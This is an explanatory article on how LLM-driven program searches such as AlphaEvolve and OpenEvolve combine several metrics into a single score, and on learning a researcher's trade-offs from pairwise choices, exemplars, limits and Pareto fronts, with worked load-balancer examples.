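# Learning a researcher's trade-offs from choices and examples in automated code optimisation

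## How a program search uses an objective, and what it would mean to learn one

A program search is an automatic method for improving software. A large language model, trained on text and code, proposes a change to a program. An evaluator runs the changed program and scores the result, and the next round of changes starts from the better programs. Researchers have used program searches to find mathematical constructions, speed up the software that trains language models and cut the cost of renting cloud computers. In July 2026, Google announced that it had opened its version, AlphaEvolve, to all its cloud customers (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). A customer supplies a starting program and an evaluator.

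Some problems come with an obvious number to maximise. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method with the problem of finding a graph on 50 points that has as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. The score is the number of edges minus a penalty for each forbidden shape. Engineering problems rarely have such an obvious score. Coolblue, an online retailer and one of the users Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote, wanted a demand forecast that was accurate over both the first seven days and the full 28, and it treated forecasting too little demand as a serious fault. Coolblue had to decide how much each of these should count, because no measurement could determine that.

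Researchers often know which of two programs they prefer but cannot write down how much of one quality they would give up for another. *Let the Barbarians In*, a University of California, Berkeley study by Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), proposed that a search could learn this trade-off from the researcher's choices or from examples of good solutions.

### Once round the loop

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known program search. OpenEvolve is an open-source rebuild of its core, and GEPA and ShinkaEvolve are open-source systems with their own methods for choosing what to improve. All four follow roughly the same cycle, which Cheng and colleagues divide into five parts.

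A round begins with a prompt containing a statement of the problem, some context such as a simulator's code, and a few earlier programs with their results. The language model returns a new program or, more often, an edit to an old one. The evaluator runs the new program on a fixed set of test workloads, usually in a simulator because the real system would be too slow. A database stores the program with its measurements. A selector then picks programs from the database for the next prompt: a parent for the model to modify and usually a few others as inspiration. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives the whole cycle in six lines of pseudocode. In the Berkeley experiments, a run lasted 100 rounds, took a few hours and typically cost less than 30 dollars.

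No person judges the programs during this loop, which runs fully automatically in all existing systems, according to *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026). Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, part of the AlphaEvolve documentation, states that AlphaEvolve cannot search on a problem if a person must judge each solution by hand. Whatever the researcher cares about therefore has to become a function that a computer can evaluate, before the search starts or at least between runs.

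### Where the score enters

A metric is one measured quality of a program, such as its running time. The score is the single number that the search maximises, and it is usually a weighted sum of metrics. *RankEvolve* (2026), a program search for document-retrieval algorithms, uses

score = 0.8 × recall + 0.2 × nDCG,

where recall is the share of the relevant documents that appear among the first 100 results, and nDCG measures how well the first ten are ordered. The weights fix an exchange rate: one point of recall is worth four points of nDCG. The evaluator also measures how long each search takes and stores the figure, but running time has no weight, so a slow program and a fast one with equal retrieval quality receive the same score. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) goes further in this direction. Its evaluator returns five metrics and sets the combined score equal to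 one of them, an index of agreement with the correct answer. The other four go into a log and have no influence on selection.

A weight is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the metric it multiplies. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* advises users to divide each metric by its starting value before adding, since otherwise a metric with no upper limit will outweigh one that runs from 0 to 1. In one case study, Cheng and colleagues evolved a program that reorders a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier computation. The score was 0.95 × hit rate + 0.05 × 1/(1 + running time), but the text describes it as an "equally weighted" average. Under this formula, the largest possible speed-up would add 0.05 to the score, the same as a rise of about 0.053 in the hit rate.

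The score matters most when the search picks parents, the programs it will modify. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a rule that sorts the programs from best to worst and gives the program at rank r a probability proportional to r^(−α). With four programs and α = 1, the probabilities are 48, 24, 16 and 12 per cent. With α = 2, the best program gets 70 per cent. At α = 0 every program has the same chance, and as α grows without limit the best program's probability approaches 100 per cent. *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (2026) explains that in OpenEvolve, too, a program with a higher combined score is more likely to guide later rounds. The score can also determine which programs stay in the database, and the model's prompt typically includes it along with the other measurements.

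A search must rank programs to choose which ones to build on, and Cheng and colleagues list evaluators that "unambiguously rank candidate solutions" among the conditions for success. If a game-playing program's score is the number of matches it wins, for example, many candidates will tie, and Google Cloud warns that parent selection then stalls. It recommends adding the fraction of possible points that the program scored, multiplied by a weight below 1, so that an extra win always outranks any number of extra points.

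The selection rule determines whether the search needs more than a ranking of programs. Under the rank rule above, changing the scores does not affect the search if the programs stay in the same order. ShinkaEvolve also offers a rule based on how far each program's score lies from the median, so the size of the gaps between scores matters. A learned objective that only orders programs correctly would be good enough for the rank rule but might work poorly with the median-based rule.

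### Two metrics on one chart

Suppose a researcher is evolving a program that compresses files and cares about the percentage of space it saves and its speed in megabytes per second. The search has produced four candidates. The last two columns give each candidate's score when each megabyte per second is worth 0.05 or 0.2 percentage points of space saved.

| Program | Space saved (%) | Speed (MB/s) | Score at 0.05 | Score at 0.2 |
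|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 100 | 65 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 200 | 60 | 90 |
| C | 45 | 150 | 52.5 | 75 |
| D | 54 | 140 | 61 | 82 |

C is slower than B and saves less space, so nobody who cares only about these two metrics has a reason to choose it. The other three form the Pareto front, the set of solutions that cannot be improved on one metric without getting worse on another. The measurements alone don't determine which of the three is best. A scores highest at a weight of 0.05 and B at 0.2, with the switch at exactly 0.1.

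A utility function gives each combination of metric values a number, higher for combinations the researcher prefers. A weighted sum is the simplest kind, but it cannot represent every preference. Program D is on the Pareto front, but no weight on speed ranks it first, because the weight would have to be above 0.15 for D to beat A and below about 0.067 for D to beat B. A researcher who must save at least 52 per cent of the space and reach at least 120 megabytes per second would still pick D, because only D meets both requirements. Representing that preference requires a nonlinear utility function.

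To some extent, the search can do without a trade-off by keeping the whole Pareto front. When an evaluator returns several named scores, AlphaEvolve maintains a front across them and draws parents from different parts of it. Google Cloud recommends no more than three to five metrics, since beyond that almost every program is unbeaten on something and the search has little direction. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also keeps a front, but it compares candidates across individual test tasks. A candidate survives if it is the best on some task, and at the end the system returns the one with the best aggregate performance. This front preserves variety during the search and does not reflect how a researcher would trade speed against space. Keeping either kind of front only postpones the decision, because anyone who wants to deploy a compressor must eventually choose between A, B and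 D.

### Choices and exemplars as evidence

In a pairwise comparison, the researcher sees two solutions and says which is better. Assuming that a weighted sum describes the researcher's taste and that they never err, preferring A to B means their weight on speed must be below 0.1. Each further answer can narrow the range.

An exemplar is a finished solution that the researcher presents as good. It implies comparisons without stating them, because a researcher who presents A as the compressor they want has presumably ranked it above the alternatives they knew of, though it is usually unclear which ones those were. An exemplar can also reveal a poor assumption about the form of the utility function. If the researcher presented D, no weighted sum of the two metrics could explain the choice, so either the utility function is nonlinear or the researcher had not considered A and B.

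People do err, especially when two options are close, so a method that learns from choices needs a choice model, an assumption about how answers depend on utility. The usual one is the logistic or Bradley–Terry model. With u(A) and u(B) for the utilities of the two programs, the probability that the researcher picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))/t)).

Equal utilities give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's utility advantage grows, faster when the noise parameter t is smaller. For the researcher whose weight on speed is 0.05, u(A) = 65 and u(B) = 60. If t = 5, the exponent is −1 and the researcher picks A with probability 0.73. With t = 1 the probability rises to 0.993, and with t = 25 it falls to 0.55. Only the ratio of the utility difference to t matters, so in practice one often sets t to 1 and scales the utilities to reflect the noise instead.

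Under this model, a single answer shifts the odds between hypotheses but rules none of them out. A researcher whose weight was 0.2 would score A at 80 and B at 90, and at t = 5 would still pick A about 12 per cent of the time. Seeing the researcher pick A therefore multiplies the odds of a weight of 0.05 against a weight of 0.2 by about six (0.73 divided by 0.12).

The probit model replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, as if the person perceived each utility with a normally distributed error. After rescaling, the two curves nearly coincide in the middle, but when one option is much better than the other, the logistic model gives a higher probability of choosing the worse one. For the t = 1 case above, that probability is about 1 in 150 under the logistic model and roughly 1 in 600 under a matching probit curve.

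When utility is a weighted sum, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression of the choices on the differences in metrics between the two options, and the coefficients are the weights. Google Cloud advises users of program search who cannot write a scoring formula to generate pairs of outputs, have an expert pick the better one in each pair, fit a logistic regression and use the fitted model as the metric. The technique comes from market research, where it is called conjoint analysis. The expert makes the choices before the search starts, so the search loop stays automatic.

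### Reward functions and finished programs

Cheng and colleagues suggest inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for learning from exemplars. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function scores how good each state or action is, and an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. IRL instead infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone assumed to be pursuing it.

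IRL fits program search only loosely. A driver on a ten-minute trip makes hundreds of decisions, each against the alternatives open at that moment, and IRL has to allow for moves that look bad now but lead to a better result later. A finished program has no such record of decisions by the researcher, who approves of it as a whole. The edits that produced it may have come from a language model and reveal nothing about what the researcher wanted. One exemplar is therefore closer to one observation than to hundreds, however long the code. The reward function then serves as the utility function, and the task becomes inverse optimisation, which means inferring the objective of an optimisation problem from solutions assumed to be optimal or nearly so.

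Some programs do act step by step once they are running. Cheng and colleagues evolved one that repeatedly decides whether to run a job on a cheap cloud machine that may become unavailable at any moment or on a more expensive, reliable one. A log of an expert's decisions in this task would suit IRL in its original sense. A log from a policy that the researcher calls good might also work, provided the researcher approves of the individual decisions and not just the total cost.

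## A load balancer whose authors struggled to set the weights

One of the ten problems that Cheng and colleagues gave to program searches comes from running large language models. Many of these models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. This saves computation, but some experts receive far more tokens than others, so the GPUs that hold them fall behind while other GPUs sit idle.

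An expert-parallelism load balancer (EPLB) tries to even out the work by distributing groups of experts across machines, copying the popular experts and assigning the copies to GPUs. Popularity shifts with the requests, so the algorithm has to run repeatedly, and a slow one becomes a bottleneck itself. The Berkeley group therefore measured both the algorithm's running time and its balance factor, which is the average number of tokens per GPU divided by the number on the busiest GPU. A factor of 1 is perfect, and at 0.66 the busiest GPU handles about one and a half times the average.

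The search started from an open-source program by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The program sorts the experts by load and places each in turn on the least-loaded GPU with room. It took 693 milliseconds and reached a balance of 0.66. An unpublished program from a leading AI company reached the same balance in 19.5 milliseconds, and ShinkaEvolve then found one that reaches it in 1.51 milliseconds. ShinkaEvolve's program assigns the sorted experts across the GPUs in order, alternating direction on each pass, which takes a few array operations instead of a slow loop.

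Anyone who cares about these two metrics should prefer the new program to both older ones, whatever weights they would choose. The weights still mattered during the search, because the zigzag sometimes made the balance worse when it first appeared, and the score determined whether such a program counted as progress. The result also doesn't rule out a program with a better balance. The group later reported a 14 per cent better load balance than the best human-designed algorithm, using a newer framework called SkyDiscover.

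### How much a millisecond was worth

*Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that the group averaged the two metrics because OpenEvolve needs a single number to maximise. The later version describes the score as the equally weighted average of the balance factor and a normalised running-time term, but does not say how the running time was normalised. Some normalisation is needed for a sensible average, because the balance factor lies between 0 and 1 and the running time is in milliseconds. *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, a blog post by Cheng, Wang and colleagues about the same task, mentions the inverse of the running time.

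An explicit formula appears in the code of CORAL, an open-source project for training coding agents, which includes an evaluator for this task taken from SkyDiscover. It may differ from the one behind the published results. With time in seconds, the score is

score = ½ × (balance + 0.002 / time).

The two terms have equal weights, but the constant 0.002 also acts as a weight. It sets the speed term to 1 at two milliseconds, and a constant ten times smaller would make speed count for a tenth as much. In the CORAL code, the clock keeps running while the evaluator simulates how the next batch of requests would fare, so the measured time includes a delay that the load balancer cannot reduce. The table shows how much the improvement from 19.5 to 1.51 milliseconds would count under three versions of the formula. The last row assumes the simulation takes 200 milliseconds.

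| Speed term | At 19.5 ms | At 1.51 ms | Equivalent rise in balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 / time | 0.103 | 1.325 | 1.22 |
| 0.0002 / time | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.12 |
| 0.002 / (time + 200 ms) | 0.0091 | 0.0099 | 0.0008 |

All three scores are "equally weighted". Under the first score, a program that took 1.51 milliseconds and put all the work on one of 32 GPUs would beat a perfectly balanced program that took 19.5 milliseconds. Under the third, the same speed-up would not offset a loss of 0.001 in balance. The speed-up counts about 1,500 times as much in the first row as in the third.

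Even with a fixed formula, the trade-off between speed and balance depends on the computer. The DeepSeek program takes about 540 milliseconds in the blog post and 693 in the later study. If the measured time covered only the algorithm, a machine twice as fast would double every speed term and leave the balance unchanged, so speed would count for twice as much.

The balance term in the CORAL code also has a hidden weight. It compares the load on the 288 individual copies of experts, not the load on the 32 GPUs. Moving a copy from one GPU to another cannot change this figure, so the last of the algorithm's three stages affects the score only through the time it takes. The evaluator records the balance between GPUs but gives it no weight. The published experiments may have used a similar measure, because their average scores for this task lie between 0.118 and 0.134. An equally weighted average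 of two terms that included a balance of 0.66 could not be below 0.33. The balance between copies is never higher than the balance between GPUs and is usually lower, which could explain the difference.

In the table-reordering score quoted earlier, 0.95 × hit rate + 0.05 / (1 + running time), the value of a second saved depends on how fast the program already is. Cutting the running time from three seconds to one raises the fraction 1/(1 + running time) from 0.25 to 0.5 and the score by 0.0125, the same gain as raising the hit rate by about 1.3 percentage points. Cutting the running time from 60 seconds to three is worth slightly less, about 1.2 points, although it saves 57 seconds rather than two. If the group had measured time in minutes, the cut from three seconds to one would have been worth 0.16 points.

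These rates affected which programs the search could build on. By round 32, OpenEvolve had found a way to order the columns that was faster but grouped the table's values less accurately. Later rounds recovered the accuracy, and the final program ran about three times as fast as the published algorithm with a similar hit rate. With a much smaller weight on speed, the search might have dropped the faster method before later rounds could improve it.

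### Compromises that no weight can reach

The form of the speed term can also determine which programs could come first. The table shows three hypothetical load balancers, with the speed term from the CORAL formula in the last column.

| Program | Balance | Time (ms) | 0.002 / time |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.60 | 4 | 0.50 |
| R | 0.68 | 8 | 0.25 |

All three are on the Pareto front, but no weight ranks R first, as with program D in the file-compression example. If the score is the balance plus w times the speed term, R beats P only if w is above 0.8 and beats Q only if w is below 0.32.

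No weighted sum can rank R first, because the midpoint between P and Q has a balance of 0.70 and a speed term of 0.30, both better than R's. No program needs to exist at that midpoint. A weighted sum would give it the average of P's and Q's scores, so R scores below that average. At least one of P and Q scores at or above the average and therefore beats R. On a chart of the two terms, the front has a dent between P and Q, and R lies in it. Lines of equal score are straight, so a line moved down from higher scores reaches P or Q before R. The same argument works for any number of metrics and for mixtures of more than two programs.

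The dent depends on how the score measures speed. If the score subtracts k points of balance for every millisecond, R scores highest for any k between 0.01 and 0.02. At k = 0.015, P scores 0.50, Q scores 0.54 and R scores 0.56. With speed measured this way, the midpoint between P and Q takes 12 milliseconds, and R is considerably faster. Replacing time with its inverse can create or remove a dent, whereas multiplying a metric by a constant cannot.

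A program search might still keep R for a while, because it chooses parents partly at random, and R's descendants could turn out well. But a search that returns the program with the highest score will not return R.

### What the Berkeley group proposed

In a short passage on open challenges, the study explains that some program searches, such as OpenEvolve, require researchers to turn intuitive trade-offs into numerical weights. For the load balancer, the group writes, "we struggled with how to weigh" balance against running time. The group adds that users also have to decide how detailed the evaluator's feedback should be, which affects the search. In the cloud-scheduling task, feedback on the five worst scenarios led to a 13.0 per cent cost reduction, compared with 7.7 per cent for a single overall figure and 10.2 per cent for a detailed breakdown.

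Cheng and colleagues then suggest the two remedies introduced earlier. A system could show the researcher several solutions, such as a faster but less fair one and a slower but fairer one, and infer the objective from the researcher's choices. Or it could apply inverse reinforcement learning to solutions that the researcher calls good. Cheng and colleagues leave testing both ideas to future work and do not estimate how many choices or examples a system would need.

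Follow-up work by the group has focused on other parts of the problem. The AI-Driven Research for Systems (ADRS) project lists optimize_anything, a common interface for different search methods, and two newer frameworks, K-Search and SkyDiscover. SkyDiscover's main target is still a single combined score from the user's evaluator. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* also calls for one overall number to maximise, alongside more detailed scores.

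Google Cloud's advice to fit a logistic regression to an expert's choices, described earlier, covers much of the first suggestion. However, the user has to organise the comparisons and fit the model before the search begins, whereas the Berkeley group imagines a system that would do this itself. OpenEvolve already allows closer integration because users can supply their own rule for deciding whether a new program replaces an old one in the database. Its example rule compares combined scores, but a user could compare programs by a learned utility function instead.

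The researchers' choices might not have contained the missing information. How much balance a saving of 18 milliseconds is worth depends on how often the load balancer runs. Suppose the model stops serving requests while the algorithm runs, and the time to serve a fixed number of requests is inversely proportional to the balance factor. The saving is then worth about 0.0002 of balance if the algorithm runs once a minute, and about 0.012 if it runs once a second. Researchers who had not worked this out would be guessing when they chose between two load balancers, and the system would learn from those guesses.

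When two metrics measure the same kind of thing, one can convert them to a common unit instead of asking about preferences. *Competition Context*, the rules of an expert-placement contest, does this with the time needed to run the model and the time needed to move experts between GPUs. Computation takes 60 seconds with perfect balance and longer when some device has more than its share. Moving one expert takes about 0.1 milliseconds, because it sends about 88 megabytes over a link that carries 900 gigabytes per second. Improving the balance enough to save 1 per cent of the 60 seconds therefore justifies moving up to about 6,100 experts. The 60 seconds is an assumption, and using 600 would make balance count for ten times as much, but an engineer can check it against how long a placement stays in use. This method works less well for qualities such as fairness or readable code, which have no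 obvious equivalent in seconds.

### Setting limits instead of weights

In the cloud-scheduling task, each job has a deadline, and the interruptible machines are typically 60 to 90 per cent cheaper than the reliable ones. A program is valid only if it meets every deadline, and valid programs are ranked by cost, so nobody had to decide what an hour's delay was worth. The best program saved 6 per cent more on average than the best published method.

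Researchers can often get a limit like this from a contract or an existing system, and it is a single number in units they understand. It also avoids the problems with normalisation, since requiring a balance of at least 0.65 means the same thing whether one measures speed in milliseconds or by its inverse. A limit can also select a program in a dent. Among P, Q and R, the fastest program with a balance of at least 0.65 is R. For the actual load balancer, the group could have asked for the fastest program that matched DeepSeek's balance of 0.66, which fairly describes the program it got.

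The multi-region version of the scheduling task shows how a limit can guide a search. Between rounds 5 and 12, OpenEvolve tried programs that cut costs aggressively. These looked promising at first but fell too far behind to meet the deadlines. By round 63, it had found a program that looks for cheap machines in other regions while there is time to spare and switches to reliable ones when a deadline is at risk. This program's schedules cost 17 per cent less than those of the group's baseline. If the score had included only a modest penalty for lateness, a program that saved money by missing a few deadlines might have won.

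Limits can also exclude good solutions. For scheduling database transactions, the group required that the scheduler's running time grow no faster than the number of transactions, and OpenEvolve only matched the best known method. In another version of the problem, where the system schedules whole batches in advance, OpenEvolve found a slower algorithm whose schedules took 60 per cent less time to execute. The two versions differ in other ways, including what the scheduler knows about each transaction, so the time limit explains at most part of the gap. But a researcher who saw only the first result would not have known that relaxing the limit could help.

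The researcher has to choose the limit before knowing what is possible. With a minimum of 0.66, a program with a balance of 0.659 fails even if it is ten times as fast, and one that reaches 0.80 gets no credit for the extra balance. The search also needs a way to score programs that fail. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a large negative score, such as −10,000, for programs that do not pass validation. The Berkeley group prefers milder penalties, because a failed program may contain a good idea. In the table-reordering task, one candidate hit a 600-second time limit. After a repair, it took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of its run.

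A steep penalty can serve as a softer limit. To evolve a program that controls network traffic, the group used the score e^(throughput − 20) − queue length / 100, with throughput in gigabits per second. Raising throughput from 19 to 20 offsets a queue 63 units longer, but raising it from 14 to 15 offsets less than half a unit. The score therefore strongly discourages giving up throughput for a shorter queue when throughput is close to 20, but barely rewards raising throughput when it is low. The best program cut the average queue by 49 per cent with almost the same throughput.

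### Returning the whole front

A search can also leave the trade-off open and return a range of programs for the researcher to choose from. Yao, Liu and colleagues built such a search, called MEoH, in *Multi-Objective Evolution of Heuristic Using Large Language Model* (2025). It evolves heuristics (fast methods that find good but not necessarily optimal solutions) and measures each one's solution quality and running time. They tested it on packing items into as few bins as possible as the items arrive, and on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

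MEoH has to rank heuristics without weighing quality against time. One heuristic dominates another if it is at least as good on both metrics and better on at least one. A heuristic that no other dominates scores 0. Any other heuristic loses points for each one that dominates it, and loses more when their code is similar. For example, a heuristic dominated by two others, with similarities of 0.2 and 0.6, scores −0.8. Heuristics with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and those with the lowest scores are removed. A heuristic that is slower and less accurate than another can therefore survive if its code is unusual, and its idea may prove more useful later in the search.

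The authors ran MEoH for 20 generations with GPT-3.5-turbo and compared it with FunSearch and EoH, two program searches that maximise solution quality alone. The table gives averages for travelling-salesman problems with up to 200 cities and packing problems with 5,000 to 100,000 items. The gap is the percentage by which a route exceeds the best known length, or the number of bins exceeds a theoretical minimum.

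| Heuristic | Route gap (%) | Time (s) | Bin gap (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 0.050 | 3.4 | 2.239 | 66.2 |
| EoH | 0.093 | 25.9 | 0.560 | 169.8 |
| MEoH, most accurate | 0.018 | 2.4 | 0.706 | 20.0 |
| MEoH, fastest | 3.563 | 0.14 | 4.326 | 6.5 |

On these travelling-salesman problems, MEoH's most accurate heuristic beat both competitors on quality and speed. But on random problems with 500 cities, FunSearch's heuristic was faster and more accurate than it. On the packing problems, EoH used slightly fewer bins than MEoH but took more than eight times as long.

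Yao and colleagues also tested whether stopping a single good heuristic early could give a similar range of trade-offs. They used EoH's best heuristic for the travelling salesman problem, which improves a route over many iterations. After 100 iterations, it was slower and less accurate than every heuristic on MEoH's front. After 2,000, its accuracy was competitive, but it took about 20 times as long. Including running time in the search had led to different algorithms, with trade-offs that Yao and colleagues could not have obtained by adjusting the number of iterations afterwards.

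This approach lets people look at real programs before they commit to a trade-off. Someone who plans routes once a night can take the accurate heuristic, and someone who replans every second can take the fast one. Neither has to set a weight. Programs in a dent in the trade-off curve also remain available, because MEoH compares heuristics by dominance instead of adding their metrics together.

The drawback is that the search may work on programs nobody wants, especially when there are many metrics. Yao and colleagues worked mainly with two objectives and tried three in an appendix. Noise is also a problem, because if two load balancers are equally fast but one has a slightly better balance, a small timing error can make the other look faster and keep it on the front.

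Choosing from a front also provides the kind of evidence that the Berkeley group wants to collect, because a researcher who picks R over P and Q has in effect answered two pairwise comparisons. In MEoH, however, the researcher chooses after the search has ended, so the choice can't direct the search towards better versions of R.

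## Learning a utility function from pairwise comparisons

A search could prompt the researcher for a few choices as it runs and use them to decide which programs to develop further. The table reuses the names P, Q and R for three new load balancers, invented for this example. Balance and speed both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The researcher's utility is w × balance + (1 − w) × speed, with an unknown w between 0 and 1.

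| Program | Balance | Speed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 + 0.10w |
| Q | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.24w |
| R | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.35w |

Suppose the researcher never errs and prefers Q to P. Then 0.90 − 0.24w is greater than 0.60 + 0.10w, so w is below 0.88. The researcher also prefers Q to R, so w is above 0.45, and the two answers together eliminate more than half of the range.

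Asking the researcher to compare P and R would narrow the range of w again, because P is better than R only if w is above 0.78. But the answer could not change which of the three the researcher should use, because Q is the best at every weight between 0.45 and 0.88.

### From cuts to probabilities

Now suppose the researcher sometimes errs, as in the probit model, and the error in the perceived difference in utility has a standard deviation of 0.05. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that w has one of five values, each with an initial probability of 20 per cent.

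| w | Best program | Chance of picking Q over P | Chance of picking Q over R | Probability after both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | R | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10% |
| 0.3 | R | 1.00 | 0.37 | 17% |
| 0.5 | Q | 1.00 | 0.54 | 25% |
| 0.7 | Q | 0.89 | 0.71 | 30% |
| 0.9 | P | 0.45 | 0.84 | 18% |

The last column is the posterior distribution over w, which is the product of the two chances, rescaled so that the five values add up to 100 per cent. The three weights that error-free answers would have excluded still have a combined probability of 45 per cent. If the researcher saw each pair four times and picked Q every time, the five probabilities would be 1, 6, 30, 56 and 7 per cent. That calculation assumes the errors are independent, which is doubtful for someone who remembers their last answer.

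### Two models and two decisions

*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) builds a complete method on this kind of inference. The method is meant for engineers who tune an internet service through slow experiments on real users and measure several metrics in each one. It starts from Bayesian optimisation, a technique for improving a design when each test takes a lot of time or money. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model's predictions, and their uncertainty, to choose the next test.

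The method uses one model to predict the metrics of untested designs and another to predict the utility of any combination of metrics. Both are Gaussian processes, which give a best guess and a margin of uncertainty at every point, with a smaller margin near the data. The utility model does not assume a weighted sum, so it can also represent diminishing returns or a sharp drop below some threshold.

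A run begins with tests of 16 or 32 designs, depending on how many parameters a design has. The person then compares pairs of outcomes, meaning combinations of metric values. If g is the utility function, the probability of picking outcome y₁ over y₂ is

Φ((g(y₁) − g(y₂)) / (√2 λ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and λ is the size of the error in perceiving each utility. The exact posterior over g has no convenient formula, so Lin and colleagues approximate it with a normal distribution centred on its peak. This is fast enough to update the model after each answer and choose the next pair while the person waits.

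To choose that pair, they maximise the expected utility of the best option (EUBO):

EUBO(y₁, y₂) = E[max{g(y₁), g(y₂)}].

If two outcomes each have an expected utility of 0.7 and the standard deviation of their difference is 0.1, the EUBO is about 0.74. It would be 0.70 if the two were certain to be equally good, and 0.54 for a pair with the same standard deviation but expected utilities of 0.5. The rule therefore favours pairs in which both options are probably good and it is unclear which is better.

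In the example with five weights, Q has the highest expected utility after the first two answers, at 0.767. The EUBO is 0.774 for Q and R, 0.768 for P and Q, and 0.766 for P and R, so the rule would select the pair Q and R again. If the answer were certain to be correct, it would raise the expected utility of the final choice by 0.007. Lin and colleagues prove that when people never err, the pair with the highest EUBO is the pair whose answer is expected to improve the final choice the most.

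When answers can contain errors, they prove that the value of the chosen question falls short of the best error-free value by at most about 0.43λ. In the example this bound is 0.015, about twice the question's error-free value of 0.007, so it would hold even for a question with no value. The rule still picks the right question, Q against R, which is the only one of the three comparisons whose answer could change the recommendation at the assumed error rate. Errors reduce its value to about 0.0006.

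After a round of questions, the method chooses new designs to test. For each candidate, it draws plausible metrics from the first model and plausible utility functions from the second. It then calculates how far the candidate's utility would exceed that of the best design tested so far, counts any shortfall as zero, and averages over the draws. A design can score well because its metrics are uncertain or because it is uncertain how much the person would like those metrics. The new results improve the first model, and another round of questions can begin. At the end, the person sees all the test results and picks a design.

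### Why the questions concern outcomes

An older approach, preferential Bayesian optimisation, learns how much a person likes each design from comparisons, without a separate model of the metrics. Someone has to test new designs before the person can compare their results, so each question may have to wait for an experiment. With a separate utility model, the person can compare earlier or predicted results and answer dozens of questions in one sitting.

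Splitting the problem also makes better use of the data. Every experiment improves the prediction of the metrics, even if the person never sees the result. The preferences learned from the person about balance and speed apply to any future design with those metrics, however different its parameters. A customer can compare two cars by speed and fuel consumption, as Wang, Branke and Poloczek point out in a study discussed below, but perhaps not by the variables an engineer would adjust.

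Asking someone to compare designs makes more sense when they are an expert who can predict how the designs will perform. In *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026), the utility function is already known, and an expert's comparisons of designs supplement the measurements. The comparisons therefore help to estimate the metrics, not the trade-off between them.

Lin and colleagues tested their method on simulated problems with three to nine metrics, including crash safety and the design of a car's cab. They wrote the utility functions themselves, and a simulated person picked the worse option 10 per cent of the time. In the main test, three rounds of 25 comparisons alternated with batches of 8 or 16 new designs. Apart from a search that knew the true utility function, the two versions of EUBO consistently found the designs with the highest utility. An adapted form of preferential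 Bayesian optimisation did worse, although its simulated person also compared outcomes and only its model was defined over designs.

EUBO worked about as well with all 75 questions asked after the first batch as with the questions spread over three rounds, and the difference was not statistically significant. The older approach did much worse with the single round of questions and made little progress after the second batch. EUBO's result is encouraging for program search, because a single session with the researcher could be followed by hours of automatic search.

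### Which questions are worth asking

EUBO's recommendations also depend on the range of outcomes it can choose from. When Lin and colleagues let it choose from a box that spanned the lowest and highest value of each metric, some questions involved combinations that no design could achieve, and the recommendations were worse. They got better recommendations by drawing a plausible version of the metrics model for each question and considering only the outcomes that this version could produce.

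A common alternative to EUBO picks the question whose answer would reveal most about the utility function. In the tests, this rule was competitive but slightly worse when it also used plausible outcomes. It can pick questions that distinguish between poor options, like the comparison of P and R above. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) describes EUBO as widely used. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) derives an exact formula for the quantity that EUBO approximates when answers contain errors. The resulting rule often beat existing ones on benchmarks, though the paper also presents a case in which it works poorly.

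Informative questions can be hard to answer correctly. In an additional test, Lin and colleagues simulated a person who erred more often when the two utilities were close, with the noise set to give a 10 per cent error rate on comparisons between good designs. On one problem, the actual error rate reached 20 per cent under one version of EUBO, against 8 per cent under the older approach. An answer that is wrong one time in ten carries at most about half as much information as an error-free one, and one that is wrong one time in five carries little more than a quarter. EUBO still performed at least as well as the other methods, so its better choice of questions made up for the extra errors.

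*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) combines comparisons with the user's requests to improve a particular metric. It uses a Chebyshev utility, which depends on whichever metric is worst after weighting and can therefore rank a program in a non-convex part of the Pareto front first. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) explains the answers with a mixture of several utility functions instead of one. Some of its questions refine one of these functions, and others help to distinguish between them. This could suit a researcher who wants speed in one setting and balance in another, but the method has to learn more from the same number of answers.

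### Building in that more is better

Someone who prefers Q to P should also prefer any program that is at least as fast and as balanced as Q. A standard Gaussian process does not include this rule and has to learn it from the answers. Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, replaced the utility model with eight small neural networks in which all the weights are positive, so that raising a metric should not lower the predicted utility. (The guarantee is not quite strict, because their activation function, Swish, falls slightly as its input rises towards about −1.3.)

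They train the networks with a hinge loss. For each comparison, the loss is

max{0, 1 − α × (g(chosen) − g(rejected))},

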